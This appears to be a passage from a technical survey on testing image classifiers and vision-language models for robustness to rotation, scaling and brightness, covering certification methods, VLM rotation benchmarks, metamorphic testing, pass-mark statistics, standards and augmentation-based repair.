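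Splitting multiplies the work, so speed matters. Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG, which rewrites DeepG's calculations so that a graphics processor can process all the pixels in parallel. It certified the same 65% of CIFAR-10 pictures as DeepG under rotations of up to 10°, in 7.6 seconds per picture instead of 2,390. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The table gives Super-DeepG's results on 100 pictures per row. Where the researchers tried several settings, it shows the fastest of those that certified the most pictures. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

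| Pictures | Range | Network | Correct when unaltered | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 4 layers | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, ±10° | 5 layers | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, ±1% | 5 layers | 79% | 75% | 0.20 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation, ±5° | From a 2024 verification contest | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling, ±2% | From a 2024 verification contest | 59% | 36% | 4.34 |

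Proofs for small networks are now quick, but the last two rows show how much certified accuracy falls on harder images, even over narrow ranges.

Developers can also train a network to be easy to certify. Yang, Laurel and colleagues built FGV, a verifier fast enough to run during training (*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, 2022). In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, FGV certified 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures under rotations of up to 10° on a network trained this way, but never more than 23% on one trained without it. On TinyImageNet, the specially trained network labelled only 26% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a developer would give up a lot of everyday accuracy for a certificate that covers 13% of pictures.

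Larger networks need a weaker kind of argument. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) analyses ImageNet networks as large as ResNet-152, as well as vision transformers. Its method, H²V, uses the points it has tested to estimate how sharply the network's output can change, then uses that estimate to calculate bounds on the output between those points. If the estimate is too low, the method may miss a narrow dip in the output and wrongly classify a picture as safe. Zhang and colleagues state conditions under which this cannot happen, and found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks even outside those conditions.

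### Voting over random changes

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for large networks without analysing their layers. It replaces the classifier with a vote among its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. For brightness, the program draws a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, adds the same amount to every pixel, and runs the network. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

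The guarantee follows from how brightness changes combine. Brightening a picture by 20 and then by a random amount is the same as adding a random amount from a bell curve centred on 20 instead of 0. The two curves overlap heavily, so most of the votes must come out the same. If the winning label's true share of the votes is at least p₁ and every other label's is at most p₂, the winner cannot change for any shift smaller than

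R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) - Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is -1.28. With σ = 30 levels and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 38 levels. If the winner's share is only 60% and the runner-up has the other 40%, R falls to 8.

Nobody can know the true shares, so the program estimates them from a sample and uses cautious limits. *TSS* takes 100,000 samples per picture for brightness and allows a 0.1% chance of error, so its guarantee is probabilistic.

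*Position* (2025) explains that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which runs the original network many times for each picture and takes a vote. A product that runs the original network only once per picture therefore has no certificate.

### Why rotation is harder than brightness

The voting argument works only if two changes in a row equal one larger change. Rotation doesn't meet this condition because turning a picture by 15° twice interpolates twice, so the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30°. Resizing has the same problem. Brightness changes avoid it only if the software doesn't clip values between the two changes, and the formula in *TSS* includes no clipping.

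Interpolation also complicates bounding. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the set of possible pictures has a simple formula for changes to pixel intensity but not for geometric changes. Certification can still fail with a simple formula, because a large brightness change alters every pixel value a lot. According to *TSS*, DeepG certified at most 0.4% of handwritten digits when brightness and contrast could each vary by 30%. For brightness alone, testing the model on every whole-number shift is easier than any proof.

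To certify rotation, *TSS* votes over random pixel noise instead of random angles. It rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles and holds a vote at each, which shows how far the pixels could change without changing the winner. It then calculates the greatest distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sampled angle. Suppose the winner at both 3.4° and 3.6° stays the same under any pixel change of up to 0.5, and every picture between those angles is within 0.3 of the picture at the nearer angle. Then the label holds at every angle in between.

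The distances don't depend on the model, so a tester can calculate them once and reuse them. The votes take most of the computation. For CIFAR-10, *TSS* gives an example with 556 angles, each of which can need up to 10,000 noisy copies. The program stops early when the result is clear.

The next table gives 2021 results for 500 ImageNet pictures. They are out of date, but they show how much accuracy can be lost in obtaining a certificate. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the pictures correctly before any change. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks the researchers tried within each range.

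| Range | Certified | Smoothed model, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, the smoothed model is far better, and its certified accuracy is almost as high as its accuracy under attack, so little uncertainty remains about its worst-case accuracy. For scaling, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 49.8%, higher than the certified network's. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but a buyer who compared only certified accuracy could well choose the worse model.

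Later work has mainly covered more kinds of transformation. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a second network to imitate a transformation in a form whose settings add up, then allows for errors in the imitation. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it certified 65.6% of pictures under rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for *TSS*. It also certified 25.0% under defocus blur, which *TSS* did not cover. *General Lipschitz* (2023), by Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, derives certificates for blur, shifts, gamma correction (a non-linear brightness change) and combinations of these.

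### What a certificate covers

Each certificate covers every angle in the range, but only for one picture. Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and the Wilson interval for the share of new pictures it would certify runs from 55% to 74%.

The proof also applies only to the rendering that the method modelled. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) simulated a camera turning sideways by up to 2.5°. They certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures when they filled the empty areas with black and 42% when they filled them with a reflection of the picture. The size of the range matters even more. On handwritten digits, the certified share was 76% for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°, although splitting the larger ranges should recover some of the loss.

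Their method is closer to a real camera than ordinary image rotation is, because it calculates how the view changes when the camera moves or turns in three dimensions. When the camera moves, it assumes a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. It also assumes that the lens distortion is known, and it leaves out grain, motion blur and changing light.

Durand and colleagues tried this kind of proof on a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. The classifier may or may not fail on the other 99%, so a tester has to search for actual failures to find out.

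### When a certificate is worth the cost

For a program that sorts holiday photographs, testing a fine grid of angles is enough. Covering 4° of rotation in steps of 0.1° takes 41 runs per picture. At the speed VGG-19 reached in the VeriVis experiments, that takes about a quarter of a second, compared with 12 minutes to test every distinct angle. Any stretch of failures that the grid misses is narrower than 0.1°, so a photograph tilted at random within that 4° range has at most a 1 in 40 chance of falling in a given missed stretch.

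A certificate is worth computing when one missed angle could cause serious harm or when an attacker can choose the angle, provided the range is narrow enough for the proof to succeed on most pictures. It is also useful when a regulator asks for formal evidence.

The tester should still run the grid first and skip the proof for any picture that fails, because a failure at one grid point rules out a certificate for the whole range under the same rendering. If 900 of 1,000 pictures pass the grid and the method certifies 850 of those, worst-case accuracy on the test set lies between 85% and 90%. The tester can then examine the 50 pictures that passed the grid but were not certified, by splitting their ranges for the proof and searching for failures at finer angles.

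## Testing models that answer questions about images

An image classifier scores every image against the same list of labels, but a vision-language model answers a question about an image in text. Its answer depends on both the image and the question, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the answer changes when a tester tilts an image of a cat, the tilt is one of several possible causes.

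### Why an answer may change

Transforming an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. "What animal is this?" has the same answer at every angle, but rotating the image by 180 degrees changes the answer to "What is to the left of the cat?" because it swaps left and right. The tester therefore has to decide, for each question and transformation, whether the answer should stay the same.

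*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a tool that makes small edits to pictures and questions but doesn't rotate pictures. Whenever a model's answer no longer matched the reference answer, a second vision-language model acted as a judge. It first decided, without seeing the tested model's answer, whether the edited input had the same correct answer as before, and then whether the tested model was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, so counting every mismatch as a failure would have included many false alarms. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them.

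The wording of the prompt can change a model's output even when the picture stays the same. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested nine models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Lee changed one word in each caption to make it false, for example by naming a different object. The largest OpenCLIP model scored the true caption higher 91% of the time, but one SigLIP model did so only 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning also shifted that SigLIP model's scores more than five times as much as the OpenCLIP model's.

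Many models also choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, whatever the angle. Two separate answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A test with one answer per picture would measure 82% consistency even though rotation doesn't affect the model. Taking the majority of five answers for each picture raises the figure to 98%. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model picks its most likely word at each step. Some services don't offer this setting, so Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) had to use the default for some proprietary models in *RotBench*.

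Software may alter the picture before the model receives it. If a service shrinks every picture to at most 1,000 pixels a side, copies sent at 2,000 and 4,000 pixels reach the model almost identical, so comparing its answers does not test size invariance. If the service cuts pictures into tiles, a shift of a few pixels can move a face onto the boundary between two tiles.

Benchmark code can hide a weakness in the same way. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) describes a case involving models that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions and a collection of photographs that includes 34 rotated ones. One model's benchmark code used a list of file names to turn these upright, and another's skipped 33 of them, so the published scores did not measure how well the models handled rotated photographs.

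### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

A tester who has ruled out all these causes may still measure the wrong ability. Studies of rotation and vision-language models test at least three:

- **Naming:** the model calls the object a cat whether the picture is upright or tilted.
- **Detecting rotation:** the model answers that someone has turned the picture, or that one picture is a turned copy of another.
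- **Predicting:** the model sees only the upright picture and answers what it would show after a turn.

Naming the object in an image tests invariance to rotation. Detecting the rotation requires an answer that changes with the angle, which is closer to equivariance. A model whose internal features were perfectly invariant to rotation couldn't detect it, because upright and upside-down versions of an image would produce identical features.

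RotBench tests whether models can detect rotation. Niu and colleagues turned each picture counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to choose the angle from four options. The table shows the share of correct answers on 50 pictures, where guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
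| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

With so few pictures, the mid-range scores have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the gap between people and models is much larger. The scores don't show whether GPT-5 would misname an object lying on its side. They matter to someone building a scanner that straightens documents, but a developer who needs only an object's name could reasonably ignore them.

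### SERGE

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared detection and naming on the same pictures. Its test set, SERGE, ranges from pictures full of recognisable content to bare shapes. It has 800 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, 52 printed and 52 handwritten English letters, and 1,623 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 scripts.

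In the rotation test, a model is given two pictures and answers the question "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture is a rotated copy of the first in half the cases and a rotated copy of a different picture in the rest. The table shows how many of the matching pairs each of six models recognised.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|---|
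| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because Qiu and colleagues turned the photographs and sketches by 90°, 180° and 270° but the characters by 10° to 90°. When they also turned the photographs and sketches by 10° to 90°, GPT-5.2 recognised 97.9% of the photographs and 91.6% of the sketches. Its weakness on sketches therefore depends partly on the angles, but it still does poorly on unfamiliar characters. Nine people who judged 60 pairs of characters from five scripts made no mistakes.

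Changes of size caused less trouble. Qiu and colleagues shrank characters to between 10% and 90% of their original size and asked models whether two pictures showed the same character. All six models answered correctly for at least 98% of printed English letter pairs, but for only 74% to 83% of Omniglot pairs. Familiarity with the script seems to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 71% of resized Greek letters with their originals, but only 4% of Braille ones.

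The models named objects much more accurately than they detected rotation. When the researchers showed the same pairs of photographs and asked for the main object, every model chose the correct name from seven options every time, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which recognised only 0.5% of the rotations. On sketches, the six models named between 94.5% and 97.5% correctly. However, each pair included the upright picture, so the models might have identified the object from that picture. A proper invariance test would show only the rotated picture.

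### The bias towards "no"

The open models score low largely because they tend to answer "no". On photographs, all six models correctly answered "no" for every unrelated pair, so they would all have scored 100% on a test of only unrelated pairs. A program that always answers "no" gets 50% on a balanced set, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 50.25%.

Pairs of identical photographs make a good control. Five of the models recognised every such pair as identical, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 7% of them. Its failure on rotated photographs is no evidence about how it handles rotation, since it usually answered "no" even when nothing had changed.

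Other models make the opposite error, answering "yes" when the characters differ. InternVL3.5-8B, tested separately, answered "yes" for every rotated pair of printed letters, but also for 84% of the pairs with different letters. Even GPT-5.2 answered "yes" for 19% of the Omniglot pairs with different characters, compared with 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was slightly more accurate over all the Omniglot pairs (76.9% against 75.6%), although it recognised far fewer of the rotated ones.

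Rewording the question can reduce or reverse the bias. Qiu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between the statement that the pictures show the same character, with one copy rotated, and the statement that they show different characters. The next table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

| Characters | Wording | Rotated pairs right | Different pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
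| Printed English | Yes or no | 6% | 99% |
| Printed English | Two statements | 81% | 100% |
| Omniglot | Yes or no | 13% | 95% |
| Omniglot | Two statements | 89% | 39% |

On Omniglot, the new wording mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that the model can't reason reliably about shape. On printed letters, though, accuracy rose from 53% to 90%, so the model was much more capable than its results on the original question suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by less than four percentage points on every set of characters, so wording can't explain its errors.

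### What the vision encoder retains

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses them to write the answer. To find out which part was at fault, Qiu and colleagues tested several encoders without the language model. They measured the cosine similarity between the features a and b of an upright character and its rotated copy:

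cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96.

Similarity was high for rotations of up to 30° and fell at larger angles, most steeply for DINOv2, while SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept higher similarity. As with the feature scores described earlier, high similarity is weak evidence of invariance unless different characters score lower.

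In a second experiment, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to identify the angle of rotation from an encoder's features for the two pictures. On scripts it hadn't seen in training, it chose the correct angle out of nine 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 11% for guessing. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder it scored 83%, yet the complete model was right on only 51% of Omniglot pairs. The classifier had the advantage of being trained for the task, but its result shows that the encoder's features still contained information about the angle.

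The researchers then trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." None of the examples involved rotation. On new sketches, the model's recognition of rotated pairs rose from 12.7% to 81.5%, and it still rejected every unrelated pair. Much of the original failure seems to lie in how the language part used the features, so a developer who saw only the low score might have replaced the encoder unnecessarily.

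### Reading a rotated string and predicting it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* with the RotOutBench benchmark. Its main part has 342 strings of one to five characters, drawn from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. Rotating a string by 180° turns each character into another of the six and reverses their order, so "6b" becomes "q9". The researchers asked nine open models, all fairly small, to read the original picture, read the rotated picture, and predict how the original would read after a 180° rotation.

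Seven of the nine models read at least 89% of both the original and the rotated strings. None predicted more than 6.14% of the rotated strings from the originals. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, for example, read 96.2% of the original strings and 96.2% of the rotated ones, but predicted only 2.3% of the rotated strings from the originals.

The models may have made even those few correct predictions without rotating the string. Six of the 36 two-character strings, such as "69", look the same upside down, so a program that repeats the string it sees would score at least 1.8%. Four of the nine models scored between 2.0% and 2.4%.

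The models' success at reading the rotated strings doesn't show invariance either. An upside-down "6b" is an upright "q9", so the models never had to read text that looked upside down. Testing that would require strings such as "house", which look upside down when rotated.

Wang and colleagues tried four other prompts, including one that explained how the characters and their order change, but no model scored above 6%. When they gave Qwen3.5-VL-9B the strings as text instead of pictures, it read all of them but correctly predicted the change for only 2.3%. RotOutBench's text test therefore measures skill at manipulating characters as much as skill with images.

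The benchmark also has 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are upside down. The models correctly described 41% to 59% of these pictures when shown the rotated versions, and 9% to 26% when they saw only the originals and had to predict what the rotated versions would show.

### Whether later models do better

Newer studies suggest that models still have trouble detecting and predicting rotation, although none repeats SERGE or RotOutBench on the latest models. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested models on rotated objects rather than rotated pictures. Nine open models could tell in 84.2% of cases whether an object had turned, but they chose the correct rough angle in only 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. They correctly predicted the view after a further turn in 28.5% of cases. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

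*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark that tested models including GPT-6 Astra, still lists misread orientation as a common type of failure. Across four pairs of systems, these errors fell from 117 to 93 when the models worked as agents. The benchmark doesn't rotate pictures, so it can't show how often rotation causes an error.

Specialised models can be fragile too. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes OG-VLM, which estimates which way objects face in space. When the researchers turned the input picture upside down, 37% of the model's estimates were within 30° of the truth, compared with at most 0.25% after a quarter turn in either direction. They explain that a quarter turn breaks the link between the top of the picture and "up" in the world.

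None of these results shows that current models misname rotated objects. SERGE's naming scores on photographs were already close to the maximum, so a useful new test would need harder distinctions, such as between similar dog breeds.

### Metamorphic testing and an underwater robot

Duan and colleagues list several tools for metamorphic testing of models that handle both pictures and text. MetaIC adds an object to a picture and ROME removes one, and both check that the model's caption changes accordingly. MetaVQA changes questions as well as pictures. For example, it negates a question and checks that the new answer is consistent with the old one.

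If a tester changes the picture and the question together, a failure could come from either change or from the combination. VLTest therefore tests the model on four versions: the original pair, the new picture with the old question, the old picture with the new question, and both changes. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model answers the other three correctly. This check, along with the judge's verdict on the combined input, ruled out 22.5% of the apparent joint failures.

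Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, worked with DNV, a company that certifies ships. They tested BLIP and CLIP, two older models, as the eyes of a robot that collects underwater rubbish. Their tool, MetaVLM, can combine six changes:

- rotation by up to 5° either way
- zoom by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3
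- stronger contrast
- a slight loss of resolution
- a slant of up to 0.15
- a sideways shift of up to 3%.

The tool searches for combinations of transformations that change the picture as little as possible and the output as much as possible. It measures each change as a fraction of the largest allowed and adds the fractions, so a turn of 3° (0.6) and a zoom of 1.15 (0.5) total 1.1. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II keeps the combinations that best balance the two aims, then mixes and alters them to make new ones.

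The researchers ran MetaVLM and a random search ten times on each of 30 pictures. On CLIP, MetaVLM found significantly better combinations for 16 pictures and worse ones for only one. On BLIP, it did better for 11 and worse for seven, so it was only moderately useful there. Its main benefit was finding simpler failures. When MetaVLM applied a single change to a picture, BLIP's output changed 92.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for random search.

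As with fuzzing, that 92.8% isn't a failure rate. It also depends on a strict rule that counts any change in the number of objects BLIP lists as a violation. Zooming in by a factor of 1.3 leaves only 59% of the original area in the frame, so a fish near the edge may disappear, and the count should then change. Zoom alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations MetaVLM found in BLIP. For CLIP, even a small change in confidence could count as a violation. With a threshold of one percentage point, 73.3% of MetaVLM's single changes were violations, but none were when the threshold was five points.

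### A protocol for text answers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model still names animals correctly when photographs tilt by up to 15°. The following steps separate the effect of the tilt from the other causes:

1. **Fix the prompt.** Choose a question whose answer doesn't depend on the angle, such as "What animal is this? Reply with one word." Record the exact wording, the model version and the temperature. Prepare a second wording to check that the result doesn't depend on the first.
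2. **Control the picture.** Rotate the pixels themselves and remove any orientation tag from the file, since software may use the tag to turn the picture back. Send every version at the same size, small enough that the service shouldn't shrink it.
3. **Show one picture at a time.** Start a new conversation for each, so that the model can't copy its answer from the upright version.
4. **Ask a control question on the untransformed image.** Put the same question about the upright photograph, after saving it with the same software. Report separately any photographs that the model already gets wrong. Ask once with no picture at all, too, because some models answer anyway. OG-VLM still gave orientations when it had no visual input.
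5. **Repeat each question.** Use five runs at each angle and take the majority answer. Run the upright version ten times, in two sets of five, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
6. **Write the matching rule before looking at the results.** For "cat", the rule might accept "kitten" and "tabby" but not "animal". Wang and colleagues used lists of acceptable words for open answers and exact matching for strings. Decide in advance how to count refusals, and check a sample by hand, because a simple word search would accept "not a cat".

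With 200 photographs, six tilted angles and two wordings, this test takes 16,000 answers. If the two upright sets agree on 97% of the photographs and the answers at 15° agree with the upright ones on 91%, roughly six percentage points of the disagreement come from the tilt or its rendering, and the other three come from chance. As before, the margin of error should be calculated with all the answers about one photograph treated as a group.

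A yes-or-no question also needs equal numbers of true and false cases, scored separately. For multiple choice, the tester should shuffle the answer letters, as Niu and colleagues did, in case the model favours one.

Reading some unrestricted descriptions is also useful. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, Mithila (2026) gave Gemma-3 a fixed prompt and coded its descriptions of rotated photographs by hand. In one case the model described an elderly man as an animal, an error that a question offering only human categories would not have revealed. The thesis included too few pictures to estimate how often this happens.

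## Setting a pass mark, repairing a model and testing it again

A model that keeps its answer on 91% of tilted photographs may be good enough for one job but not for another. Someone therefore has to write a requirement that sets the pass mark for the job. They have to do this before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a mark the model has already reached.

### Writing the requirement

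A usable requirement specifies the attribute, the range, the score, the threshold and the pictures it covers, and gives a reason for each. Suppose a camera at the gate of a goods yard labels each arriving vehicle as a lorry, van or car, and installers may mount the camera up to 10° off level.

| Part | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Rotation in the picture plane | The bracket may sit crooked, but the camera always faces the gate |
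| Range and step | -10° to 10° in steps of 1° | 10° is the installers' tolerance, and a pilot test with half steps found no extra failures |
| Score | Accuracy at each single angle | The camera stays at one unknown angle, so all its pictures have the same tilt |
| Threshold | At least 95% at every angle, shown with 95% confidence | The yard receives 200 vehicles a day, and its clerk has time to correct ten labels |
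| Pictures | Photographs from such gates by day and night, one per vehicle | The model will see nothing else, and ten photographs of one lorry are not ten independent tests |

The reasons show what to change when conditions change. If the yard grows to 400 vehicles a day and still has one clerk, the threshold has to rise to 97.5%. Worst-case accuracy would be too strict a score for a camera that stays at one angle.

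### How many pictures the test needs

The first 95% figure is the accuracy the yard needs. The second means that a model whose true accuracy is below the mark should have at most a 5% chance of passing.

If the true accuracy at some angle is exactly 95%, the model labels n photographs without an error with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the smallest possible test is 59 photographs with no errors. A larger test can allow c errors, where c is the largest number for which

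Σₖ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summed from k = 0 to c.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs from n. The table shows that the smallest test fails good models too often.

| Photographs | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 97% | Chance if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 37% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 83 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

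These chances are for one angle, and the model has to pass at all 21. The chance of a wrong pass is still at most 5%, because a model that is below 95% accurate at some angle must pass the test at that angle. But a good model is more likely to fail, because it can fail at any of the 21 angles. With 1,000 photographs, a model that is 97% accurate at every angle would fail at one or more of them about 74% of the time if its errors at different angles were independent. They aren't, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount. With 2,000 photographs, it is at most about 4%, however much the errors overlap. The yard therefore needs about 2,000 photographs, which means 42,000 runs of the model.

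### What standards and law ask for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. ISO (2021) issued Part 1, an overview, as a technical report. In Part 2, ISO (2023) covers formal methods, which may end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Invariance testing belongs mostly to Part 3, on statistical methods, which ISO (2025) circulated as a draft. Voting has closed, but ISO still lists the draft as under development.

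The draft calls invariance "stability" and gives invariance to rotation as an example. It requires an organisation to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it based on the task, the setting and existing good practice, but it doesn't specify a number. The organisation must also test each change separately, where possible, and test meaningful combinations of changes.

The draft's rule for such tests counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below a threshold. Taken literally, this rule is lenient when the test is small. If the threshold is 5% and 4 of 100 pictures fail, the system passes, although its true failure rate could be almost 9%. A tester can prevent this by including a confidence level in the requirement, as the yard did.

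Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions for use to declare the accuracy levels and metrics (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Article doesn't define "appropriate". Its second paragraph leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

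The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. In general, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer planning a large repair to an older system should therefore ask a lawyer whether the repair counts as such a change.

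The regulation cites the delay in standards as one reason for the new dates. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to specify accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists their "AI trustworthiness framework" among the standards still in development. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on the accuracy part.

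Neither Article 15 nor the ISO draft sets a threshold, so a claim that a model "meets the standard for rotation" means little without the threshold used and the reason for choosing it.

### Training on transformed pictures

If the model fails, the usual first repair is data augmentation. Each time a picture comes up in training, the software applies a random transformation from the family, so over many passes the network trains on the picture at many angles. This adds little computing time.

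A stronger version tries ten random members and trains on the one with the highest loss. It is a rough way of solving

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, (x, y) for a training picture and its label, and L for the loss. In words, it looks for the weights that do best on the hardest version of each picture. Each picture needs ten forward passes, in which the network calculates an answer, and one backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Ordinary training needs one of each. If both kinds of pass cost about the same, the work rises from 2 units to 11, close to the sixfold increase in training time reported in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

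Logan Engstrom and colleagues measured both of those repairs on the rotations and shifts described earlier. They also tried voting, in which the software makes several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture, labels each one and returns the most common label. The table gives their ImageNet results, which are now dated.

| Training | Original pictures | Original pictures, with voting | Full grid | Full grid, with voting |
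|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random changes | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Plain augmentation gained less than two points on the full grid and lost ten on the original pictures. Worst-of-ten training gained 21 points on the grid without losing accuracy on the originals. The gains depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, plain augmentation alone raised full-grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, and worst-of-ten training raised it to 69.2%. Training on a slightly wider range than the tested one, up to 40° instead of 30°, added another two or three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the wider range raised accuracy by one point with plain augmentation but lowered it by more than two with worst-of-ten training.

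### Sensei

Ten random tries often miss the hardest version of a picture, and the next pass starts again from nothing. Sensei, a tool described by Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, carries its search over from one pass to the next. It uses a genetic algorithm, which treats each candidate change as a list of settings, such as a rotation of 10°, a shift of 2 pixels and a slant of 0.05. For each picture, it does the following:

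1. It makes new candidates, either by altering one setting of an old candidate or by joining the first settings of one to the last settings of another. From (10°, 2, 0.05) and (-20°, -3, -0.1) it might make (10°, -3, -0.1).
2. It discards any candidate outside the allowed ranges and applies the others to the original picture, so that changes never pile up.
3. It trains the network on the version with the highest loss and keeps the best candidates for the next pass.

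Gao and colleagues tested networks on five sets of pictures, including traffic signs, clothes and faces. The next table shows average worst-case accuracy under three changes (rotation, shifting and slanting) and under six, which add zoom, brightness and contrast. They left the two face networks out of the six-change test because colour changes affect faces too much.

| Training | Three changes, 15 networks | Six changes, 13 networks |
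|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Random changes | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Sensei did best on every network, and its lead over worst-of-ten training was larger with six changes, where random tries cover less of the range. With ten candidates per picture, Sensei takes about as long to train as worst-of-ten does. A faster version skips pictures on which the network already has a very low loss. On the CIFAR-10 networks, this version took 120 minutes on average, compared with 192 for worst-of-ten training, and its accuracy was between half a point and two points lower than Sensei's across the five datasets. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study, also found that a genetic search beat two random methods, and concluded from interviews with developers that augmentation must not slow training down.

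Gao and colleagues also tried guiding the search by neuron coverage instead of high loss. Accuracy was about the same (69.9% against 70.7% on CIFAR-10), but training took 50% longer, which is one more reason to doubt that coverage is worth the time it takes.

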